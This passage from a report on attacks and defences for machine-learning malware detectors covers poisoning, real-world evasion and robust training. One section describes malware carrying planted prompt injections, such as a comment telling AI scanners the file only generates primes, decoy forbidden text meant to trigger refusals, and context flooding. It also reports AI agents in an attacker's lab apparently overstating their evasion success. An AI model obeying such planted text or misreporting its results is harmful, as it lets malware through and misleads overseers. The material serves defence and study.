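Waiting before training on a new file gives vendors time to correct early mistakes, and Joyce and colleagues waited at least 30 days for their labels. In the 2010 experiment, however, waiting a week and a half only made the false labels look better supported. Delay helps if somebody checks the file independently in the meantime. But a model with a 30-day wait has not been trained on the past month's malware or legitimate releases. A vendor can partly make up for this by immediately blocking confirmed new malware by its exact hash, while keeping the file out of the training set until the wait is over.

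Limits on each source's influence have to be strict to be effective. If no uploader can supply more than 0.1% of the training set, an attacker needs ten accounts to reach the 1% used in the backdoor experiment and only three to reach 0.25%. But a much lower limit would shut out honest contributors of rare software, which vendors need most.

A vendor that can't tell who is behind an account can filter out suspicious files instead. Severi and colleagues tried three filters on a training set containing 6,000 poisoned files whose triggers used only the 17 editable features.

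| Filter | Simple trigger: poisoned files removed (clean files lost) | Stealthy trigger: poisoned files removed (clean files lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, which looks for unusual files | 6,000 (11,480) | 204 (8,927) |
| Spectral signatures, which remove the 15% with the highest outlier scores | 961 (44,999) | 328 (45,000) |
| Clustering, which looks for tight groups | 3,372 (93,430) | 1,607 (115,282) |

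The isolation forest did well against the simple trigger, but only when the researchers restricted it to the 32 most important features. The stealthy trigger got past all the filters, but it was a weaker attack. The classifier still detected 83.20% of malware carrying it, compared with 55.80% for the simple trigger. In the stealthy case, clustering discarded more than a third of the 300,000 benign training files. Such filters probably remove a disproportionate share of new and unusual software, so the model adapts more slowly to those programs.

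Before releasing a model or signature, a vendor can also run it on a protected collection of files that the product must never block, such as operating system components, printer drivers and popular installers. This regression test would have stopped Microsoft's false detections if the collection had included the three programs. But Chung and Mok later described two allergy attacks that get past a check against a collection of normal traffic. The test also can't reveal a backdoor, because the protected files are benign and a backdoored model still allows them.

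Testing delays each release, and a failed test delays it further. If one new signature flags a protected file, the vendor can withdraw that signature and release the others. The vendor can't remove a single faulty detection from a learned model this way, so it has to add an exemption for the file or retrain the model. Customers keep the old model until the new one passes.

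## What attackers have been seen doing outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out almost all the attacks on learned models described so far. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often criminals or state-backed groups do the same. A successful evasion may leave no record, and analysts can rarely tell from an altered file whether its author calculated, guessed or copied the change. Most of the evidence comes from case studies and from security vendors' reports about their own customers.

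### Why attackers rarely need to calculate anything

At a seminar on the security of machine learning in July 2022, several people from industry remarked that real attackers guess. Building on that remark, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers choose the easiest method that works, which is seldom to calculate a change from a model's gradients.

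Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems, and found no incident caused by an input that somebody had optimised against a model. A security company also gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent websites. In July 2022, the model was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which experts had to examine by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training set. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple, decades-old tactics and no sign that attackers had used gradients.

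This is good evidence that simple tactics work, but weak evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe how a commercial detector of this kind sorts pages. It blocks a page when the model is highly confident that the page imitates a known brand, treats the page as benign when confidence is low, and sends the cases in between to a person. A page that an attacker had optimised well enough would get a low score and never reach human review. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their conference slides, in answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

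A phishing page that passes the detector still has to deceive a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had got past the commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others as fake. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made. The people who made them had apparently put little effort into deceiving people, so they seem unlikely to have attacked the model carefully.

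The structure of large detection systems also makes calculation less useful to attackers. Facebook's spam detector, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers that mix learned models with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as query-based attacks. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system's response reflects several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell what caused it. A change optimised against one model may also have no effect on the others.

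Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it needs, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 competition to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 queries but submitted first, so a criminal short of time might well prefer its method. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

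Apruzzese and colleagues also quote the view that the expensive part of cybercrime is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious trait in common, rather than optimising a deceptive input.

There still seem to be no known cases of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence of one, but it cites earlier work for this and did not search for new incidents.

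### When the model is the easiest target

Nasr and colleagues agreed that gradient attacks are rare in practice, and for the same reason, but they presented Gmail as a counterexample. Getting Gmail to misroute a file took less work than disguising malware from a specialised scanner, so they argued that an attacker in this setting should prefer gradient attacks to guesswork.

They also pointed out that writing malware and deceiving a model take different skills, so different people may do each. Calculation could then be less work than it seems, because a specialist could develop one method and apply it to many malware writers' files.

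The experiment shows that a model can be the easiest target, but it doesn't show that any criminal has attacked one this way. Gmail's router was also unusual because its exact parameters were public. Nasr and colleagues suggest that defenders aim to keep the model from being the weakest part of the system, rather than require it to withstand every attack.

How much a vendor should pay for that depends on how common the attacks are. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, worked out a break-even point. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks on the model, and *z* the accuracy that the vendor gives up by making the model robust. Suppose every attack deceives the ordinary model, the robust model handles attacks as well as any other input, and all errors cost the same. Ignoring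 the cost of training, the two models are then equally good when

*z* = *A* × *p*

For example, if an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. Training Gmail's router on attacked files lowered its accuracy by at least two percentage points. By the same calculation, that would be worthwhile only if more than about 2% of all files were attacks on the router.

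If misrouting an attacker's file did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share would fall to about 0.02%, or one file in 5,000. Raff and colleagues recommend that most companies improve ordinary accuracy and manage attacks by other means. They cite a survey in which only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. A company that sells malware detection is in a different position, because an adversary wrote every malicious file it receives and missing one can be very expensive.

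### A laboratory for testing malware

Attackers who guess how to evade a detector still have to check their guesses. *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, published by the British security company Sophos in June 2026, describes a laboratory that an attacker built to do this. Sophos linked the laboratory to known ransomware and data theft operations.

Investigators found the attacker's laboratory after an unfamiliar computer, registered under a Sophos customer's account, raised alerts about malicious files in a test folder. The laboratory was a collection of virtual machines. One ran Sophos's endpoint agent, another ran CrowdStrike's, and a third had no EDR agent and served as a control. A tester can use a control to tell whether a program failed because a product stopped it or because the program never worked. The attacker also tested against Microsoft's Windows Defender.

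About a dozen AI agents, which were language models with access to software tools, did much of the routine work. Each had an assigned role, such as testing malware, writing documentation or setting up machines. They were instructed to read published security research, extract techniques from it, try them and report the results. The project produced nearly 80 modules, which tested more than 70 techniques.

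People still directed the work. Sophos described a structured engineering cycle that included human review, in which AI mainly coordinated tasks and supported experiments.

The claimed results are doubtful. The agents first reported a high failure rate, but after several rounds of changes they reported that the modules bypassed the products almost every time. Sophos found that the documented test output did not necessarily support this, and said the reason was unclear. The agents may have exaggerated, or the records may be incomplete. Sophos has an interest in doubting the claim, since its own product was one of the targets. The 70 techniques are therefore those the attacker tried, and nobody has published a reliable count of how many worked.

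According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), the same operator later used the laboratory's output to deploy ransomware and steal data. The operator evidently thought some of the tools were good enough to use. This doesn't show which products the tools got past, or whether they would have done so without the testing.

The case supports the argument that attackers guess. The attacker tested whole products, which shows whether malware gets through but not whether a model, a rule or a sensor failed. But the case weakens the argument's claim about cost. If cybercrime is expensive because attackers have to build varied tools, AI agents that write and test those tools make it cheaper. Attackers could then try many more variants before using one.

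Testing against a real product is also risky for the attacker, because an EDR agent sends data about activity on the computer to its vendor. The vendor can look for a newly registered computer that repeatedly encounters related pieces of unknown malware, especially if it isn't used for normal office work.

### How much AI-linked malware reaches customers

Vendors have also tried to measure how often malware with some connection to AI appears in real attacks. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, published by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, McBroom (2026) collected 405 samples and searched the company's records for them. Only 12 (3%) had appeared on customers' computers running the company's endpoint product.

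Most of the others were demonstrations, ordinary malware with an AI product's name attached, or files that companies had submitted to test their own defences. Many of the demonstrations could not have harmed anyone outside a test. Some pointed only at the computer they ran on, and some were ransomware with a payment address from which nobody could withdraw the money.

The 3% figure says less about real attacks than it seems to, for several reasons:

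- The collection was very broad. It included cryptocurrency miners whose only connection to AI was "ChatGPT" in the filename.
- The endpoint records cover December 2024 to June 2025, more than a year before the report appeared. A sample that attackers first used after June 2025 could not be among the 12.
- The search looked for exact hashes, so an altered copy of the same malware would not have counted.
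- Each sample counts once, however many victims it reached. One of the 12, a fake recipe application, appeared in more than 50 organisations and produced over 9,600 alerts.

Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest in the report's conclusion that existing products stop AI-linked malware. McBroom states that the company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. But the collection contains only files that somebody had already recognised as malware, so it can't show how the products perform against malware that nobody has identified.

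The fake recipe application used a simple deception that required a signing certificate but no knowledge of any model. Its valid digital signature at first suppressed detection based on the file's static properties. The product then detected that the signer was rare among the customer's programs and that the file's contents looked almost completely random, a common result of packing or encryption. A cloud sandbox provided the final verdict.

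Sophos has published a rough count from its own investigations. Over the 12 months to 29 June 2026, it tagged 86 cases in its managed detection service for AI involvement, reviewed each one, and confirmed 34 as hostile activity. It found four more by other means, including the testing laboratory.

Both companies counted attackers' use of AI in general, including malware written with a language model's help and fake AI products. The counts suggest that such activity was still uncommon among these companies' customers, but they don't measure how often anyone tried to deceive a model.

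### Text planted for language models

Some attackers now write text meant for the machine-learning model itself. Security companies and analysts increasingly use large language models for triage, the first sorting of suspicious files. The model may summarise what a script does, explain one of its functions or judge whether it is malicious.

A triage tool extracts readable text from the sample, including code, comments and strings, and gives it to a language model in a single input with the developer's instructions and the analyst's question. Language models learn to follow instructions in their input, and current ones cannot reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from material they should only examine. If the file contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it, a problem researchers call prompt injection.

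The attack easily meets the constraints that make other kinds of evasion difficult. A computer ignores comments when it runs a script, so a planted comment can't break the malware. The attacker also doesn't need a substitute model, a gradient or repeated queries.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), written for Cisco's threat research group, Talos, examines malware that contains text addressed to AI systems. It covers four malware families and 84 samples collected from January 2025 to July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. A comment at the top tells AI systems that they need not analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers, although it contains no code that does so.

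Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes FRUITSHELL as a tool for penetration testers, whom companies hire to probe their defences, so its origin may not be criminal. But Fetterman notes that Google's threat analysts reported it in use in the wild. In the 15 months after the script first appeared on VirusTotal, the same comment appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors. Copying a comment takes seconds and no expertise, which helps explain why this method spread when gradient attacks apparently did not.

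Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Other techniques did worse, and the figure comes from tests rather than attacks on customers, but a one-in-three chance is still valuable when an attempt takes almost no effort. The practical effect depends on the decision layer. If a product releases files whenever the language model classifies them as harmless, the attacker gets through about a third of the time. If other scanners also have to pass the file, one misleading answer may not be enough to get it released.

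#### Provoking a refusal

An attacker can also benefit when a model gives no verdict. ESET, a Slovak security company, found an example in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used early in an attack on a Ukrainian target. A comment in the script contained a decoy request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and concluded that it was meant to make an AI scanner refuse the request and stop before reaching the malicious code, which would have downloaded more malware.

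Many language models run behind a guardrail, a separate safety filter that checks the model's input and output. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* explains that when a guardrail responds to forbidden content, it cuts off the answer and returns a refusal. The analyst never sees the model's analysis, even if the model could have identified the malware. A vendor that tests only how accurately a model classifies malware will miss this weakness.

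ESET describes related tricks in malicious software packages, which developers download and build into their own programs. In one campaign, attackers placed fabricated system instructions and forbidden content before the malicious code, and told any model reading the file to report it as clean. In another incident, a package repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window (the limited amount of text it can process at once) before the model reached the malicious code.

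The GuardBreaker script is good evidence that the group expected an AI scanner among its target's defences, but ESET doesn't report that it deceived any scanner. According to Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), older methods such as pattern-matching rules, code parsing and behavioural detection still work on files with planted text. The trick mainly threatens tools that send a file to a language model first and act on its answer.

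### Rules for triage with a language model

Fetterman advises keeping language models in the analysis but building the tools so that text inside a sample is treated only as evidence, never as instructions. A tool can pass the sample separately from the analyst's question and mark it as untrusted. Current models can still follow instructions in text marked this way, so the tool should also limit what a deceived model can do. For example, it could let the model describe code and point to suspicious lines, but not close an alert or add a file to an allowlist. ESET warns that giving models access to other tools, such as unpackers, creates more for attackers to exploit, because they might hijack the models' calls to those tools to deliver or run malware.

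Removing comments before the model reads a script would defeat the simplest versions of the attack, but not versions that put the same text in a string the program uses. The tool should search the comments for planted text before removing them, or it will destroy useful evidence.

A refusal means that the model has not examined the file, so it should never count as a clean verdict. ESET recommends running further checks when output is missing, and not letting any single language model declare code safe. The first checks should be automatic, because attackers could otherwise fill the analysts' queue with files designed to provoke refusals.

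| Result of triage | Possible causes | Response of the decision layer |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls the file clean | The file is harmless, the model made an ordinary mistake, or planted text steered it | Don't release the file on this evidence alone |
| The model refuses to answer | A guardrail responded to something in the file | Record the file as unexamined and run other scanners or a sandbox |
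| The answer is missing or covers only part of the file | The file exceeded the context window, or the tool failed | Hold the file if possible and examine the rest by other means |
| The model calls the file malicious and cites specific code | The code is malicious, or the model misread it | Check the cited code with another tool before taking drastic action |
| A search finds text telling an AI system to skip or clear the file | Somebody tried to steer the analysis, or the file is research material | Raise suspicion, whatever the model answered |

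Planted text is itself a sign of malice, because ordinary software has little reason to tell a malware analyst that it is harmless. Fetterman points out that the text must be readable to affect a language model, so a defender can always detect it. This is true in principle, but the text may appear only after unpacking, and a search for known phrases will miss a reworded version. The nine scripts with FRUITSHELL's comment were easy to find because the wording was unchanged.

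A rule against such text also needs exceptions, because security researchers publish examples of it and many legitimate software projects contain instructions for AI coding assistants. A detector should look for text meant to prevent or influence a security analysis, not for every mention of AI. A vendor should measure the rule's false positive rate on ordinary source code before using it to block files. Until then, a match can send the file to a sandbox, where comments have no effect on what the program does.

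## Making the classifier harder to deceive

Vendors can make a classifier harder to evade by training it on altered malware, by building it so that certain changes can never lower a score, or by taking a vote across its verdicts on many altered copies of each file. These defences cover different kinds of change and have different drawbacks. None of them helps if the sensing stage gives the model the wrong data.

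### Training on altered malware

In adversarial training, the developer generates malware that deceives the current model, labels it malicious and trains the model on it. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, give the usual statement of the goal, which comes from image recognition. In simplified notation, the developer looks for the model that achieves

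min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a file's list of features, *y* is its correct label, and θ is the model's internal numbers. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's output is. The inner part searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that maximizes the loss. The outer part adjusts θ to minimize that maximum loss, averaged over the training files. Software can rarely find the true worst change and uses the worst one it finds, so developers still need to test how well the trained model resists attack.

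The size limit ε suits photographs better than malware, which only has to keep working. A better formula for malware replaces *x* + δ with φ(*T*(*z*)), the features of a real file *z* after changes *T* that keep it working. But this requires software to build every altered file and usually run it in a sandbox. Editing lists of features is much faster, so developers would save a lot of work if training on edited lists also protected against real files.

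### The PDF experiments

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested this shortcut on four PDF malware classifiers. In each round, they ran an attack, added the altered examples to the training set and retrained the classifier. They stopped when the attack found nothing new or after a fixed number of rounds.

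One version of each classifier was trained on edited feature lists, and another on working PDFs made by EvadeML. EvadeML is a 2016 attack that uses a genetic algorithm to insert, delete and swap objects in a PDF. For each version, the table shows how many of 100 new malicious PDFs EvadeML failed to get past the classifier.

| Classifier | Features | Original | Trained on edited feature lists | Trained on working PDFs |
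|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 paths through the PDF's structure | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost | 961 paths, with similar ones merged | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| PDFRate-R | 135 measurements of content and metadata | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| PDFRate-B | The same 135, recorded only as zero or not zero | 100 | 100 | Not needed |

The shortcut protected PDFRate-R, but EvadeML still got 38 files past SL2013 and 30 past Hidost. Training on working PDFs protected all three vulnerable classifiers, although the researchers started from only 40 malicious files. Training on working PDFs also barely affected accuracy on ordinary files, whereas the shortcut noticeably lowered Hidost's detection rate at false positive rates below 1%, where real products have to operate.

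PDFRate-B records only whether each measurement is zero. This made the classifier resist every attack without any retraining, which surprised the researchers. The choice of features can evidently matter as much as the training.

#### Features an attacker cannot remove

An edited feature list can describe a malicious PDF with its malicious script removed. An attacker can't use such a file, so training on it may teach the model little about real attacks. Tong and colleagues therefore looked for conserved features, which an attacker can't change in isolation without breaking the malware. In a PDF, these include the objects that hold a script and those that make the PDF reader run it.

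Very few features qualify. At the National Academies workshop, Vorobeychik, who worked on the study, counted eight among SL2013's roughly 6,000 features and seven among Hidost's roughly 1,000. A detector can't rely on these features alone, because many harmless PDFs have them too. Ordinary statistical methods for selecting features don't find them. Some of the best statistical clues, such as a missing author name, only reflect an attacker's laziness, and the attacker can easily fix them.

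The researchers trained on edited lists again, but made the simulated attacks more realistic by not letting the software change the few conserved features. Hidost then resisted all the EvadeML attacks, and SL2013 resisted 90%. The method kept most of the shortcut's speed, but somebody still had to work out which features the malware needed.

Vorobeychik also described an attack that wrote important PDF keywords in an alternative notation, which one implementation of PDFRate failed to decode. The version trained on EvadeML's files missed the altered malware. The version trained on edited lists with fixed conserved features still caught it, even though the notation hid some of those features. The first version may have learned to recognise traces of the single attack it was trained on. The vendor should still fix the decoding error in the parser rather than rely on the model to compensate for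 it.

### Android retraining and sandbox reports

Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison for Android malware in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, retraining three detectors, including DREBIN, on either edited feature lists or working apps. Retraining on the edited lists gave little or no protection against working attacks and sometimes lowered the detection rate. The gap between the two kinds of retraining reached 96%. The PDFRate results are therefore an exception, and a vendor should test retraining on edited lists against real files before relying on it.

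In the Android study, Berger and colleagues found that retraining on one working attack could also help against others, whereas the PDF classifiers trained on EvadeML did badly against different attacks. This may be because the Android attacks were similar. At least two of them hid suspicious strings by encoding them, so learning to resist one probably helped the model resist the other. Berger and colleagues also warned that too many rounds of retraining can overfit the model to one attack and make it less accurate on ordinary apps.

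Tsingenopoulos and colleagues applied adversarial training to a model from a widely used commercial antivirus product. The model's input is the report that a sandbox produces after running a program. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to alter these reports, but only in ways an attacker could achieve by modifying a compiled program without breaking it. They then retrained the model on the altered reports and let the agent attack again. After several rounds, the agent's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%.

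This is good evidence that training can close a known set of weaknesses in a commercial model. The zero applies only to the kinds of change the agent could make. The researchers excluded changes to the malware's source code, although its author would normally have that code, and they tested one component rather than the whole product. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues stress that adversarial training makes a model resistant to particular changes and can make it weaker against others. They recommend first listing the changes attackers can really make, then training against all of them and possibly no others.

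### Models whose scores added content cannot lower

A monotone model guarantees more than adversarial training, provided the attacker can only add content. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give a short proof. Let *P* be a malicious file and *P*′ the same file after the attacker has added content. The proof needs two conditions:

- Added content never lowers a feature, so φ(*P*) ≤ φ(*P*′) for every feature in the list.
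- Raising a feature never lowers the model's score, so *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′) whenever *x* ≤ *x*′.

Putting the first condition into the second gives

*f*(φ(*P*)) ≤ *f*(φ(*P*′))

If the original file scores above the threshold, the altered file does too. The proof holds however much the attacker adds, and it doesn't depend on keeping anything secret from the attacker, so it also holds against a white-box attack.

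The toy linear model breaks the second condition because each benign string lowers its score by 0.4. Setting that weight to zero leaves

score = −1.0 + 2.0 × *packed* + 1.5 × *call*

The malicious program now scores 2.5 however many benign strings the attacker adds. But the model has become less accurate because it can no longer use evidence that a program is harmless. A legitimate packed program with three benign strings and no suspicious call used to score −0.2, and now it scores 1.0 and causes a false alarm. The vendor could raise the threshold from 0 to 1.0, but the product would then miss malware that makes the suspicious call but isn't packed, because it scores only 0.5.

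#### What removal and replacement can still do

The guarantee doesn't cover removing or replacing content. Unpacking the malicious program lowers its score from 2.5 to 0.5. Replacing only the suspicious call with an equivalent function that the detector doesn't measure lowers the score from 2.5 to 1.0. An attacker who does both gets a score of −1.0, which is below the threshold of 0, and evades the model.

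A developer can limit how far replacement lowers a score. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) describes "low-cost" features, whose values an attacker can easily change, and a training goal that limits how far changes to all of them together can lower a score. If the call were the only low-cost feature in the toy model, replacing it could remove at most 1.5 points. Every file that scores above 1.5 would then stay above the threshold, but files with lower scores might not.

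*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that full monotonicity had reduced an earlier classifier's detection rate over time by 13%, and instead proposes narrower guarantees based on the branches of a PDF's structure. For example, deleting content from any two main branches should not make a malicious PDF pass. Unlike monotonicity, this guarantee covers some removals, but it doesn't cover an attacker who edits a third branch.

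#### The features have to be monotone too

Many standard features do not meet the first condition of the proof. Suppose 90 of a file's 1,000 bytes have a suspicious value. If the attacker adds 1,000 bytes with other values, the count remains 90 but the proportion falls from 9% to 4.5%. The EMBER feature set contains many such proportions, so the proof's guarantee does not apply to a monotone model that uses it.

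Gimenez and colleagues compared EMBER with a set of 40 features, chosen because an attacker without the source code would find their values hard to lower. All the models are boosted decision trees. Each was tested with eight attacks on 200 malicious programs it had detected. In the table, accuracy is the chance that a malicious file scores higher than a benign one (random guessing gives 50%), and resistance is the share of the malicious programs that none of the attacks got past the model.

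| Features and training | Type of model | Accuracy | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Ordinary | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen features | Ordinary | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen features | Monotone | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER without features that attacks had lowered | Ordinary | 93.8% | 100% |
| EMBER without features that attacks had lowered | Monotone | 86.7% | 100% |
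| EMBER with adversarial training | Ordinary | 97.6% | About 95% |

With EMBER, the monotone model lost accuracy and gained no resistance. Better features accounted for most of the improvement in resistance, even in ordinary models. However, each attack had only 60 seconds per file, so a slower or different attack might still succeed against an ordinary model that scored 100%. The proof covers the monotone model with the 40 features, but only against attackers who can't lower the values of those features.

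Gimenez and colleagues also partly countered replacement, in which an attacker exchanges one Windows function for another that does the same job. Windows often offers several such functions. The exchange lowers one function's count and raises the other's, but their sum stays the same. The researchers trained a neural network whose first layer learned such combinations from 1,033 altered programs and passed them to a monotone classifier. Its resistance was 96.0%, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network, and its accuracy was slightly higher. The layer can learn only about replacements that appear in its training examples.

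#### Looking for the most suspicious part of an app

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tried to make monotonicity less costly with multiple-instance learning. This approach treats an app as a collection of items and the whole collection as malicious if at least one item is. Their Android detector, MalSets, works in four steps:

1. A static analyser lists the app's permissions, function calls and other features as pieces of text.
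2. A general text model and a small neural network turn each piece of text into 200 numbers.
3. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps only the largest number found anywhere in the app.
4. It multiplies these maximums by weights that can't be negative and adds them up to get the score.

If a suspicious item has the value 0.9 in one position, the maximum for that position stays at 0.9 even after a thousand benign items with values of 0.3 are added. Most earlier neural networks for this task add up the contributions of all the features in their first layer, so benign items can cancel out suspicious ones. MalSets can also handle names that did not appear in its training data, which matters because 85% of the distinct features in the test period were absent from the training year.

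The researchers trained the detectors on Google Play apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for the 30 months from July 2022. MalSets had an average F1 score of 38.4 out of 100, about a fifth lower than the 48.1 for a version without the restriction on weights. Three other monotone detectors scored 23%, 37% and 65% lower than their ordinary versions. Every detector in the study scored low, so the differences are more informative than the scores themselves.

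A white-box attack that added up to 100 fragments of benign code evaded the unrestricted version about 96.5% of the time. Neither it nor four other attacks ever evaded MalSets. The proof already implies this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed. Herzog and colleagues excluded removal and obfuscation from their scope. They also calculated how each fragment would change an app's features instead of rebuilding every app.

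In another test, the attacker altered every malicious app, and the apps that analysts labelled each month could include altered ones. The unrestricted version learned from these, which reduced the attack's success rate to 24.5%. Its F1 score was 36.7, or 30.3 when the attacker added enough content to raise the model's confidence that the apps were benign. MalSets stayed at 38.4. A vendor that rarely encounters such attacks, and labels them quickly when it does, would probably do better with the unrestricted model. The guarantee makes MalSets safer when attacks are common or likely to go unnoticed.

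### Voting over altered copies

Randomised smoothing gives an ordinary classifier a guarantee against small changes. As Ponte and colleagues explain, the detector makes many copies of a file, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority verdict. A small change by the attacker affects only some copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

For example, suppose the noise blanks out a random 90% of the bytes in each copy, and the model classifies 75% of the copies as malicious. If the attacker replaces one byte, the new byte is visible in only 10% of the copies, so the malicious share can't fall below 65%. With two replaced bytes, at least one is visible in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the copies, so the share can't fall below 56%. With three, it could fall to 47.9%, which is less than half. The detector can therefore certify that replacing any two bytes won't change its verdict,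 but can't certify this for three.

Blanking out 99% of the bytes would extend the certificate to 28 bytes if the vote stayed at 75%. The model would then classify each copy from only 1% of the file, so the vote would probably be less accurate. The detector also estimates the vote from a limited number of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability but not with certainty.

De-randomised smoothing avoids that uncertainty by dividing the file into fixed pieces, classifying each one and taking a majority vote. If 70 of 100 pieces look malicious, an attacker who replaces 19 of them still loses by at least 51 to 49. But an attacker who appends 41 benign-looking pieces wins by 71 to 70. A certificate for replaced content does not cover added content unless its calculation includes additions.

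A detector can also certify a wrong verdict if the model classifies malware as benign by a large majority. The guarantee covers only changes up to the stated size, and Demetrio and colleagues' strongest attacks on Windows detectors added about a megabyte. For this reason, Gimenez and colleagues consider size limits unrealistic for malware. They also note that an earlier use of randomised smoothing on Windows programs significantly reduced accuracy.

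Smoothing also has practical drawbacks. The detector has to run the model many times for each file. In their benchmark, Ponte and colleagues set most models to a false positive rate of 1%, but left the certifiable ones at a plain majority vote because moving the threshold could interfere with the certificate. A vendor that needs a false positive rate below 0.1% may therefore have to recalculate the certificate or give it up.

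### Staying robust as malware changes

Concept drift forces vendors to keep updating their models, and an update can undo earlier protection. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that adapts to new malware by training on many older labelled files and a few recent ones. It learns to represent both groups similarly, so that what it learned from the older files still applies.

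The researchers attacked AdvDA in two ways. A white-box attack made small changes to the feature values without producing a file. MalGuise used only the detector's scores and rearranged the path a working program takes through its instructions, without changing what the program does. With no defence, the first attack always succeeded and the second succeeded 13% of the time. Adversarial training reduced these rates to as low as 3.2% and 5.1% when the researchers tested each defence against the attack it had trained on.

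Training on altered feature values gave no protection against MalGuise, and models trained on MalGuise's programs remained fully vulnerable to altered feature values. The failure against MalGuise is more worrying for a vendor because that attack produces real programs. That failure is also consistent with the PDF and Android experiments, in which training on edited feature lists often failed against working files.

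The best training data also depended on the attack. Against changes in feature values, the researchers had to alter both old and new training examples, because attacks still succeeded 28.6% of the time when they altered only the new ones. Against MalGuise, altering only the new malware was enough to cut the attack's success rate to 5.1%, with about the same detection rate on ordinary files as before. Altering the old malware too cut the success rate to 3.2%, but it reduced malware detection by 32% to 44% and increased the resources needed for training 76.8-fold. Few vendors would accept that for a further reduction of 1.9 percentage points, especially if they had to repeat the work with every update.

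*EXE-Bench*, the benchmark by Ponte and colleagues, also measures how well detectors cope with drift. It tests the 30 models on files collected five years after the training data, in successive four-month periods. Expert-designed features, which had an advantage under attack, also held up best over time. Most of the neural networks that read raw bytes were accurate at first but did badly against drift, attacks or both.

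*EXE-Bench* also scores speed, because endpoint software often runs on laptops without a graphics processor. A model that takes *t* seconds per file gets a speed score of e⁻ᵗ, which is 0.90 for a tenth of a second and 0.14 for two seconds. The benchmark combines the scores for accuracy, drift, attacks and speed into one ranking. Buyers should look at the separate scores, since a mail gateway that can hold a message for several minutes needs speed much less than an endpoint agent.

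### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Hoffman (2021) argued in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* that making a classifier harder to deceive usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. He wrote the paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. A machine-learning model uses any pattern that helps it predict the right answer, including patterns with no causal connection to that answer. His example is an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An attacker can make it mistake a husky for a wolf by adding snow to the picture. A developer can stop the model from using snow, but it then has less information and makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

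Hoffman concluded that developers can't optimise a malware detector for both disguised and ordinary malware at once. A model that ignores easily faked signs of harmless software may resist disguised malware but miss more of the ordinary kind or raise more false alarms.

The later results on monotone models support him. Excluding benign evidence lowered MalSets' F1 score by a fifth, and monotone trees with the 40 chosen features were 16 percentage points less accurate than ordinary trees. Training Gmail's file router on attacked files also made it less accurate on ordinary files.

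Other results show that the trade-off is not universal. When Tong and colleagues trained Hidost on working PDFs, its resistance rose from 2% to 98%, and its detection rate at very low false positive rates also improved. In Gimenez and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised resistance from 75% to about 95% with no loss of accuracy. The way PDFRate-B recorded its features was enough to give it full resistance to EvadeML and excellent accuracy on ordinary files.

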